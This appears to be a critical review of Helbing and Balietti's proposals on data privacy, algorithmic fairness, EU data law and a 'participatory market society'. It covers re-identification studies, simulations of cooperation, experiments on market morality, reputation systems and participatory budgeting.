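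He requires B to be positive and larger than U, the total loss to people the company wrongly rejects. Suppose an insurer classes 900 people as good risks and 100 as bad, and is wrong about 5% of the first group and 30% of the second. Let A be 100 francs, D 500 francs and E 20,000 francs. Then B is 39,500 francs. The 30 wrongly rejected people lose 600 francs each, so U is 18,000 francs, and the insurer meets both requirements.

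Passing the test means only that the winners could compensate the losers. The formula doesn't require them to, so Helbing also asks for compensation schemes. He would rather rely on public scrutiny than on a new agency, and suggests that companies upload their algorithms so that scientists and citizens can test them for discrimination. But he also wants the standards to be binding, which requires someone to enforce them against companies that refuse to upload their algorithms.

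### Privacy and independent thought

In chapter 8, Helbing uses the secret ballot to dispute the common view that only people with something to hide need privacy. Democracies let people vote unobserved because voters who fear an employer or a neighbour may not vote as they think. He applies the same reasoning to new ideas, which nearly always start with a minority. If people adjust to what others expect, fewer of these ideas will appear or spread. In *Qualified trust, not surveillance, is the basis of a stable society*, Helbing (2013) adds that people under surveillance censor themselves.

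There is some evidence of self-censorship. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell sharply after the Snowden revelations of June 2013. The drop shows that some people avoided reading about a sensitive subject, but not that innovation declined, which would be much harder to measure.

Helbing and Balietti rely on a laboratory experiment. Participants guessed the answers to factual questions, such as the number of murders in a given year, and earned money for being close. When they guessed alone, their answers varied widely but the range included the truth. When they saw one another's guesses, the answers converged, often on a range that no longer included the truth. The experiment is good evidence that seeing other people's opinions can mislead a group, but surveillance is a different situation because it involves other people seeing your opinions.

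The secret ballot is the better argument, but it does not fit Helbing's main remedy of letting individuals control their own data. Voters may not waive the secrecy of the polling booth, because anyone who could prove how they voted could sell their vote or be pressured to reveal it. Helbing and Balietti notice the same problem with car insurance. If some drivers accept tracking in return for a lower price, the others may have to accept it too or pay more. Individual control would not protect them, and the law might have to forbid some exchanges even when both sides agree.

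### Using data without exposing people

Helbing and Balietti still want researchers to use data on a large scale, because they think society cannot understand crises without it. Their simplest method is voluntary participation, in which people would share particular data for a stated purpose and a limited time, and could withdraw. But volunteers are usually younger than average, so researchers would have to correct for this bias.

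Removing names is not enough to protect privacy when a data set records many details about each person, because a rare combination of details can identify someone. Helbing and Balietti would therefore store the details on separate computers and let trusted institutions produce safer versions of the data for everyone else. One such version is an artificial data set without real individuals, as in the FuturICT bid.

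Coarse-graining means keeping only as much detail as a task needs. A traffic service can use phones to measure congestion without data on who is calling whom, and a filter can reduce a microphone recording to a noise level that doesn't reveal the words. Helbing and Balietti propose doing this on the person's own device, before it sends any data.

A phone can also add a random error to the position it reports. If the typical error is one kilometre, a single report locates somebody only to within about a kilometre. But independent errors largely cancel out when many reports are averaged. The error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of reports, so the average position of 10,000 people would be accurate to about ten metres. This also weakens the protection of anyone who reports repeatedly, because 100 reports from the same home, each with a fresh error, would locate it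 to within about 100 metres. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, addresses this weakness by limiting how much all the released answers together can reveal about any one person. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census.

Pseudonyms would let people act online without giving their names. A public office would give each person one electronic identity, on a card with a random number that even the clerk would not know. In cases of serious crime, two thirds of a group of independent authorities could combine their keys to reveal the owner. Requiring two thirds of them makes abuse harder, but the system would still have a built-in way to unmask everyone, which a government could use if it controlled enough of the authorities.

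### Open data and re-identification

In chapter 8, Helbing proposes to "open up data to all", as states once used public schools to open reading and writing to everyone. But the chapter's reading list has a heading on the difficulty of anonymising data, and the two examples under it show how risky opening up data would be.

In 2006, Netflix published the film ratings of almost half a million subscribers after removing their names. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that eight ratings with approximate dates were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong. They identified two subscribers by comparing the records with public film reviews. A 2013 study by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues used 15 months of phone location traces from 1.5 million people. Four places and times were enough to single out 95% of them, and making the data coarser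 helped only a little. Coarse-graining therefore protects privacy much better for totals, such as the number of phones in a district, than for individual traces.

The conflict does not affect all data, as nobody can re-identify a person from weather measurements. Helbing also concedes in chapter 9 that not all data would have to be open. In chapter 10 he suggests a better solution, in which people would send their algorithms to an encrypted store and receive only statistics. De Montjoye helped design a system of this kind, openPDS, which Helbing recommends for managing data from household sensors. An app can query openPDS and get an answer without receiving the underlying data.

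Answers to questions about the data can reveal private information even when the data itself stays closed. Anyone who learns the total salary of ten colleagues, and then the total for nine of them, can work out what the tenth earns. Opening the answers to everyone is still much more defensible than opening the data, but the store would have to refuse some questions, and deciding which ones would give its operator considerable power.

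### The trusted web

Chapter 11 combines these methods in a design for a new internet, the "trusted web". It is based on an encrypted file format that Helbing and Balietti named "Helbietti". Each file would record its owner, its authorised readers and an expiry date, and would check the time with a trusted server before opening. If the owner deleted the original and the authorised backups, every other copy would stop working. Someone who regretted a party photograph could withdraw it this way years later.

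Anyone who can see a picture can copy it by photographing the screen. Helbing and Balietti admit this for films but still promise owners "perfect control" over distribution. They cite Vanish, a system for self-destructing data, as a first step, but other researchers soon showed that an attacker could collect its encryption keys before they expired.

The proposed trust management system would let users rate both content and one another's ratings, and it could temporarily slow the connections of people who cheated. A "personal data purse" would hold each person's data and let them correct it and decide who may use it. Each use would trigger a micropayment to the person and to the company that had collected the data. The payments might make companies more careful about which data they use, but would also reward people for giving up privacy, and the poorest would have the strongest reason to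 accept.

### From recommendations to law

The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 and has applied it since May 2018. The GDPR and later EU laws cover much of what Helbing and Balietti recommended.

| Recommendation in chapter 11 | EU law in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| People can inspect and delete data about themselves free of charge | The GDPR gives rights to see, correct and, with exceptions, erase personal data |
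| Companies may not demand data that a service does not need | The GDPR limits collection to what is necessary for a stated purpose |
| Fines exceed the likely profit from selling data illegally | Fines can reach 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Users can sue together | A 2020 directive lets approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers |
| Everybody can get an electronic identity | Member states must offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026 |
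| A few standard licences, marked by colour, replace long terms of use | The GDPR allows standard icons but does not require them |

The match does not show that the paper influenced the law. Europeans already had the right to see and correct their data under a 1995 directive, and many others were calling for reform.

The European Commission has been stricter than the book about charging for privacy. Helbing and Balietti would let companies charge more, within fair limits, for a version of a service that uses less personal data. In November 2023 Meta began asking European users of Facebook and Instagram to pay or accept personalised advertising. The Commission fined Meta 200 million euros in April 2025, under a separate law on large platforms, for not offering an equivalent service that used less personal data.

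In November 2025 the Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR. They would let browsers pass on a user's privacy choices automatically, much as chapter 11 suggests. They would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company with no reasonable means of identifying the people in it. The Netflix case shows the risk, because whether a company can identify someone depends on what other data it can find, and that changes over time.

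The EU's AI Act has banned social scoring since February 2025, for companies as well as governments. Nobody may use AI to rate people over time by their behaviour or personal traits if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to bad treatment out of proportion to what they did. The ban would cover a welfare office that penalised people for their social contacts, but an ordinary credit score calculated from unpaid bills remains legal. For credit scoring, and for pricing life and health insurance, the Act requires tests of accuracy and data quality, which is close to what Helbing asks for in chapter 10. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest.

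The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. In a case about Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a score counts as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In February 2025 it added that people can demand an understandable explanation of how a company used their data to reach the result. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act applies to national security, so these rights do not protect people from the secret services.

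## The participatory market society

In chapter 5, Helbing compares his participatory market society with a planned economy and with today's markets.

| | Planned economy | Conventional market | Participatory market society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical decision-maker | A central planner | "Homo economicus", who maximises only their own payoff | "Homo socialis", who also gives weight to the payoffs of others |
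| Who decides | An elite, for everyone | Each person, though few have much influence | Each person, with real influence and with others in mind |
| Who regulates | The government | The government | The participants |
| Wealth | Equal shares | Very unequal shares, partly evened out by benefits | Higher on average, with fair shares based on merit |

The higher and fairer wealth in the third column is a forecast, because nobody has lived under that system, unlike the first two.

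Helbing wants the new system to solve social dilemmas such as overfishing and tax evasion, in which everyone would gain if all cooperated, but each person gains more by not cooperating.

### Correcting markets by law

Economists usually recommend changing what people gain or lose. If a factory's smoke costs its neighbours 50 francs a tonne, a tax of 50 francs a tonne makes the owner take that cost into account. The tax works even if the owner is selfish and has never met the neighbours. It also binds people who would ignore a friendly request. They can take their complaints to court, and voters can remove a government that sets the tax badly. Public institutions can also support people who are too ill to earn anything and might get nothing if income were distributed by merit.

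This approach has had some success. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments phased out nearly all the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Emissions from the power stations and factories in the EU's carbon market roughly halved between 2005 and 2024, although cheaper renewable energy also contributed.

Helbing objects that regulation is expensive, keeps growing and reduces the diversity that innovation needs. He cites the failure of an international carbon tax, which does show a weakness of regulation, since no government can tax the whole world. He also cites public debts of around 100% of yearly output, but states borrow for pensions, bank rescues and wars as well as for regulators.

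Helbing is more cautious in a footnote. He accepts that the most efficient self-regulation may include some hierarchy, and he doesn't expect reputation systems to replace control from above in the next few decades. He is therefore proposing a mixture of the two for the near future, and his table exaggerates the contrast between them.

The political economist Elinor Ostrom supplied better evidence for Helbing. She studied villagers who had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation channels for generations without the state running them. But these villagers could usually keep outsiders out, watched one another and punished repeated offences more heavily, whereas Helbing needs a system that works among strangers.

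### Friendliness on a grid

Grund, Waloszek and Helbing (2013), in *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences*, simulated a population of selfish agents to see whether considerate ones could replace them. Chapters 4 and 5 are based on this work.

The agents fill 60% of the squares on a 30-by-30 grid, and each plays a "prisoner's dilemma" with everyone in the eight squares around it. If both players cooperate, each gets R = 1. If both defect, each gets P = 0. If only one defects, the defector gets T = 1.1 and the cooperator gets S = −1. A player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet two cooperators do better than two defectors.

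Each agent chooses the move that gives it the higher utility U, given what its neighbours did last:

U = (1 − f) × own payoff + f × neighbours' average payoff

The "friendliness" f ranges from 0, for an agent that cares only about itself, to 1. Applying the formula to a single game gives two thresholds.

- **The neighbour cooperates.** If the agent cooperates too, both get 1, so U = 1. If it defects, it gets 1.1 and the neighbour gets −1, so U = 1.1(1 − f) − f = 1.1 − 2.1f. Cooperating is better if f is above 0.1/2.1, or about 0.048.
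- **The neighbour defects.** If the agent cooperates, it gets −1 and the neighbour gets 1.1, so U = −(1 − f) + 1.1f = 2.1f − 1. If it defects, U = 0. Cooperating is better if f is above 1/2.1, or about 0.476.

Agents below the first threshold always defect, and those above the second, whom Grund and his co-authors call "idealists", always cooperate. Agents in between cooperate if enough of their neighbours do. With five neighbours, an agent with f = 0.2 needs four of them to cooperate, but an agent with f = 0.4 needs only one. Helbing gives 0.4 as the typical value of f in experiments with people.

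In each round, 5% of the agents die at random, and children of the survivors replace them. An agent's chance of becoming a parent depends on its actual payoff, so friendliness brings no direct reward. Children inherit their parent's f, but 5% mutate. Of these mutants, 80% get a random value between 0 and the parent's f, and the rest get one between the parent's f and 1.

All agents start out selfish. They stay selfish if children settle at random, but if children settle in the nearest free square, friendliness and cooperation eventually rise within a few generations. An idealist born among moderately friendly agents can lead them to cooperate. The cooperators then earn more from one another and have more children, who settle nearby and enlarge the cooperative cluster. Helbing calls people whose decisions depend on one another in this way "networked minds".

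### Mutation, migration and kinship

Helbing stresses that none of the rules favours friendliness by itself, but mutation does at first. The mutant children of a parent with friendliness f have an average of

0.8 × f/2 + 0.2 × (1 + f)/2 = 0.1 + 0.5f

which is higher than f whenever f is below 0.2. Mutation alone therefore pulls the average up to 0.2, about four times the first threshold. Helbing reports this figure and rightly says that it doesn't explain the 0.4 found in people. It doesn't start cooperation either, because agents at 0.2 need so many cooperating neighbours.

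Cooperation has to start with idealists, who are born more often and reproduce more easily in the model than Helbing suggests. He says they are born very rarely, but the published rates imply about three per generation even in an entirely selfish population of 540. He also says that idealists whom everyone exploits never have children, but that holds only if all eight surrounding squares contain defectors. The model adds 8 to every payoff to avoid negative numbers, so an idealist with five defecting neighbours still has a fitness of 3, compared with 8 for a defector among defectors.

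The result also depends on children staying near their parents, which makes it close to kin selection. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping can spread if the recipient's gain, multiplied by its relatedness to the helper, exceeds the helper's loss. On the grid, friendly agents mostly help neighbours who have inherited the same friendliness. Helbing answers that cooperation also arose between two unrelated families in one version of the simulation. But 95% of children in that version still settled near their parents, so friendly agents tended to have friendly relatives nearby.

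Other researchers had already studied how preferences evolve, an approach that *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, a 2023 review, calls "indirect evolution". Hetzer and Sornette (2009), in *Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment*, used an evolutionary model to study how concern for others leads people to punish cheats at their own expense. In 2013 Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull published a more general theory of "homo moralis", who gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In their theory, evolution favours a weight that matches how strongly similar types tend to meet each other. Grund and his co-authors mainly added the cascade, which explains why the change can be so sudden. In a later model, from *Competition between self- and other-regarding preferences in resolving social dilemmas* (2024), concern for others can also spread from within, even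 when selfish cooperators are more productive.

The dependence on staying close to home is awkward for Helbing, because he wants a global, mobile, online economy and his own model predicts that mobility favours homo economicus. *Individual Choices in Dynamic Networks* (van Dolder and Buskens, 2014), an experiment on forming networks, also provides some evidence against "networked minds". People cared about others' outcomes when the task amounted to a simple two-person decision, but showed little sign of doing so in more complex networks.

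### The dispute over "Homo Socialis"

*Homo Socialis* (Gintis and Helbing, 2015) extended the idea into a common framework for economics and sociology. In this framework, people choose consistently but may value honesty, fairness and other people's welfare as well as income. The *Review of Behavioral Economics* published the paper with comments.

Hodgson (2015), in *A Trojan Horse for Sociology?*, objected that no evidence could refute such a theory. If a diner orders steak one day and fish the next, a theorist can always say the circumstances changed. He also argued that people who help others to maximise their own utility are not really altruistic or moral. Vernon Smith (2015), in *Adam Smith*, thought the framework merely rescued the old economics by adding other people's payoffs to what each person maximises. Paul Ormerod, who had endorsed *Thinking Ahead*, doubted in *A Comment on Gintis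 and Helbing* (2015) that people can generally assign probabilities to future outcomes.

Hodgson's first objection has less force against the grid model, because researchers could measure a person's f in one game and use it to predict that person's choices in another, and the prediction could fail. But Helbing (2015), in a reply also titled *Homo Socialis*, wrote that people's different motives, such as possessions, novelty and empathy, should not be merged into a single utility. In that case f is only a rough simplification. He also described an experiment in which a simple rule correctly predicted 96% of individual decisions but got the group's behaviour wrong, because small deviations can set off cascades. This is as good an argument against confident forecasts about a society of homo socialis as it is against relying on homo economicus.

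### Do markets make people less moral?

Helbing claims that today's markets undermine ethical behaviour, and cites a 2013 experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech in which participants could earn money by letting a laboratory mouse die. Of those who decided alone, 46% accepted 10 euros or less, compared with 72% of sellers who bargained in a market.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that the individuals had decided once, while the traders had played ten rounds. They repeated the experiment with a different harm, the loss of a 60-franc donation for a leprosy patient's surgery, and separately varied whether participants traded in a market and how many rounds they played. The table gives the share of participants who were willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less in at least one round.

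| | One round | Ten rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding outside a market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The original difference reappears between the top left and the bottom right, but nearly all of it comes from repetition. Markets may still do some harm. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) combined 45 experiments by different teams, with 18,123 participants, and found that competition worsened moral behaviour by less than a tenth of a standard deviation on average, though the effect varied greatly between designs. This gives little support to the idea that people would behave much better under different economic institutions.

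### Reputation in place of regulators

Helbing proposes reputation as a substitute for the familiarity of village life. A seller may lose nothing by cheating one stranger, but has a reason to be honest if the next hundred customers can read about it. He cites a study in which eBay sellers with better reputations could charge more. Reputation works on selfish people too, so this part of his plan doesn't depend on homo socialis.

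Helbing wants people to rate products and sellers on many criteria, such as quality, working conditions and pollution. Each user would choose a filter that weighs the criteria and sources they trust, and could modify and share it.

Cheats can undermine ratings by buying praise, threatening critics or starting again under a new name. Ratings also tend to be uninformative. In 2015 Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis reported that the median eBay seller had 100% positive feedback. American regulators banned the sale of fake reviews in 2024, using top-down regulation to protect a bottom-up system.

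Reputation also does little to restrain a polluter whose customers live elsewhere. Helbing suggests that digital assistants could warn people about harmful deals and arrange compensation when one side gains more than the other loses. If a factory gains 100 francs from something that costs its neighbours 60, a payment of 80 leaves both sides 20 francs better off. But the assistant can't make the factory pay, and Helbing names no one who could, except the authorities he hopes to rely on less.

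Critics may also fear that such ratings would turn into social scoring. Helbing answers that no company or government would set the score, and that someone might rank badly under one filter and well under another. This does differ from a single official score, but most people would probably keep whatever filter came with the system. If landlords and employers all used the same few filters, a bad rating could follow a person everywhere, and nobody would be responsible for hearing an appeal. The EU's ban on social scoring would help in some of these cases, but that protection also comes from a law.

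Helbing saw Amazon, eBay, app stores and social media as early signs of a decentralised economy. Instead, a few companies came to dominate. Buyers go where most sellers are, sellers go where most buyers are, and a seller who leaves usually loses the ratings earned there. Nobody had to plan this concentration, so it is self-organisation with a bad result. Even GitHub, the software-sharing site that Helbing gives as a model, has belonged to Microsoft since 2018.

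He would respond that reputation systems must be open, decentralised and under users' control. The social network Bluesky comes fairly close because it has let users choose among feeds designed by other people since 2023. But dominant platforms have little reason to open up, and the EU has had to pass a law to make the largest messaging services connect with smaller rivals.

### Qualified money

Helbing would also give money a reputation. Each unit of "qualified money" would have a record of its origin and past uses, and a conversion factor based on that record would raise or lower its value. Money earned from clean production could be worth more to customers who care about the environment. Euros in a depressed country could lose value against euros elsewhere, which would make that country's exports cheaper. He argues that ordinary money can only go up or down, which gives the financial system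 too few ways to adapt. He calls the idea "somewhat speculative" and would keep ordinary money alongside it.

Ordinary money is useful because a shopkeeper can accept a banknote without asking where it has been. Bitcoin transactions, by contrast, are public, and some exchanges freeze coins that they trace to a crime, so an honest person who accepts such coins may bear the loss. A record of transactions also threatens the privacy that Helbing defends elsewhere in the book. He would let owners decide what to reveal, but people would suspect money whose history was hidden. And if savers expected their country's euros to lose value, they would try to move them abroad before that happened.

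### Projects and sensors

Temporary projects would take over some of the work of companies and political parties. Consumers would become "prosumers", who help make what they buy. A group might hire designers and engineers to develop its own car, partly from other companies' components, and disband when the work was done. Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain, show that large projects can work without a conventional company. But anyone can copy an encyclopedia for almost nothing, whereas a car needs money in advance, safety tests and somebody to answer for its faults after the project has ended. Workers may also lose security. Helbing mentions Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that matches people with small online tasks, as an example of new forms of work. A 2018 study by Kotaro Hara and colleagues found that the median worker there earned about two dollars an hour.

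In chapter 13, Helbing describes how the Planetary Nervous System would work. Citizens would install the sensors in their homes, gardens and phones, and decide who could see the readings and for how long. An app called Nervous would not save the original data, but Nervous+ could save it for people willing to share it. Volunteers would write programs for the sensors and earn reputation or access to premium services that others would pay for. If the project faced competition, it might delay publishing some of its code, usually by less than two years, which fits badly with its promise of maximum openness.

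The network matters to Helbing's economics because it could measure externalities, the effects of a decision on people who had no part in it. For example, a sensor can record how loud a bar is at midnight. But who should compensate whom depends on whether the neighbours have a right to silence or the bar has a right to stay open, which a measurement can't settle.

### Trials

Helbing's group built a version of the app, Nervousnet, and tested it in December 2014 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Hamburg. It never grew into the planned planetary network, so it could not show whether measuring externalities changes how people behave.

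The Finance 4.0 team in FuturICT 2.0 developed a prototype closer to qualified money. Users could create digital tokens for actions they considered valuable, such as planting a tree, and specify how others had to prove they had done them. Mark Ballandies, a member of Helbing's group, tested the effect of such rewards in a randomised experiment with 132 participants, who received tokens for sharing information, some bringing money and others reputation. The rewards partly crowded out people's own motivation to share, and the two kinds of token influenced each other's effects when combined. Any system that uses many kinds of money at once could face the same problems.

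Participatory budgeting has gone better. In 2023 the Swiss town of Aarau let residents decide how to spend 50,000 francs on local projects, and Helbing was among the researchers who studied the vote. Under the usual method, a town funds the most popular projects until the money runs out, so one large group can take nearly everything. Aarau instead used the "method of equal shares", which gives each voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project only if its supporters' shares can cover the cost. About 1,700 people voted on 33 projects, and 17 won, compared with the seven that the usual method would have funded.

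This trial is the best practical evidence for Helbing's approach, because voters decided how to spend real money and more of them got something they wanted. But it was small, with a budget of a little over two francs per resident. The town provided the money and adopted the voting rule, so residents took part through a public institution rather than replacing it.
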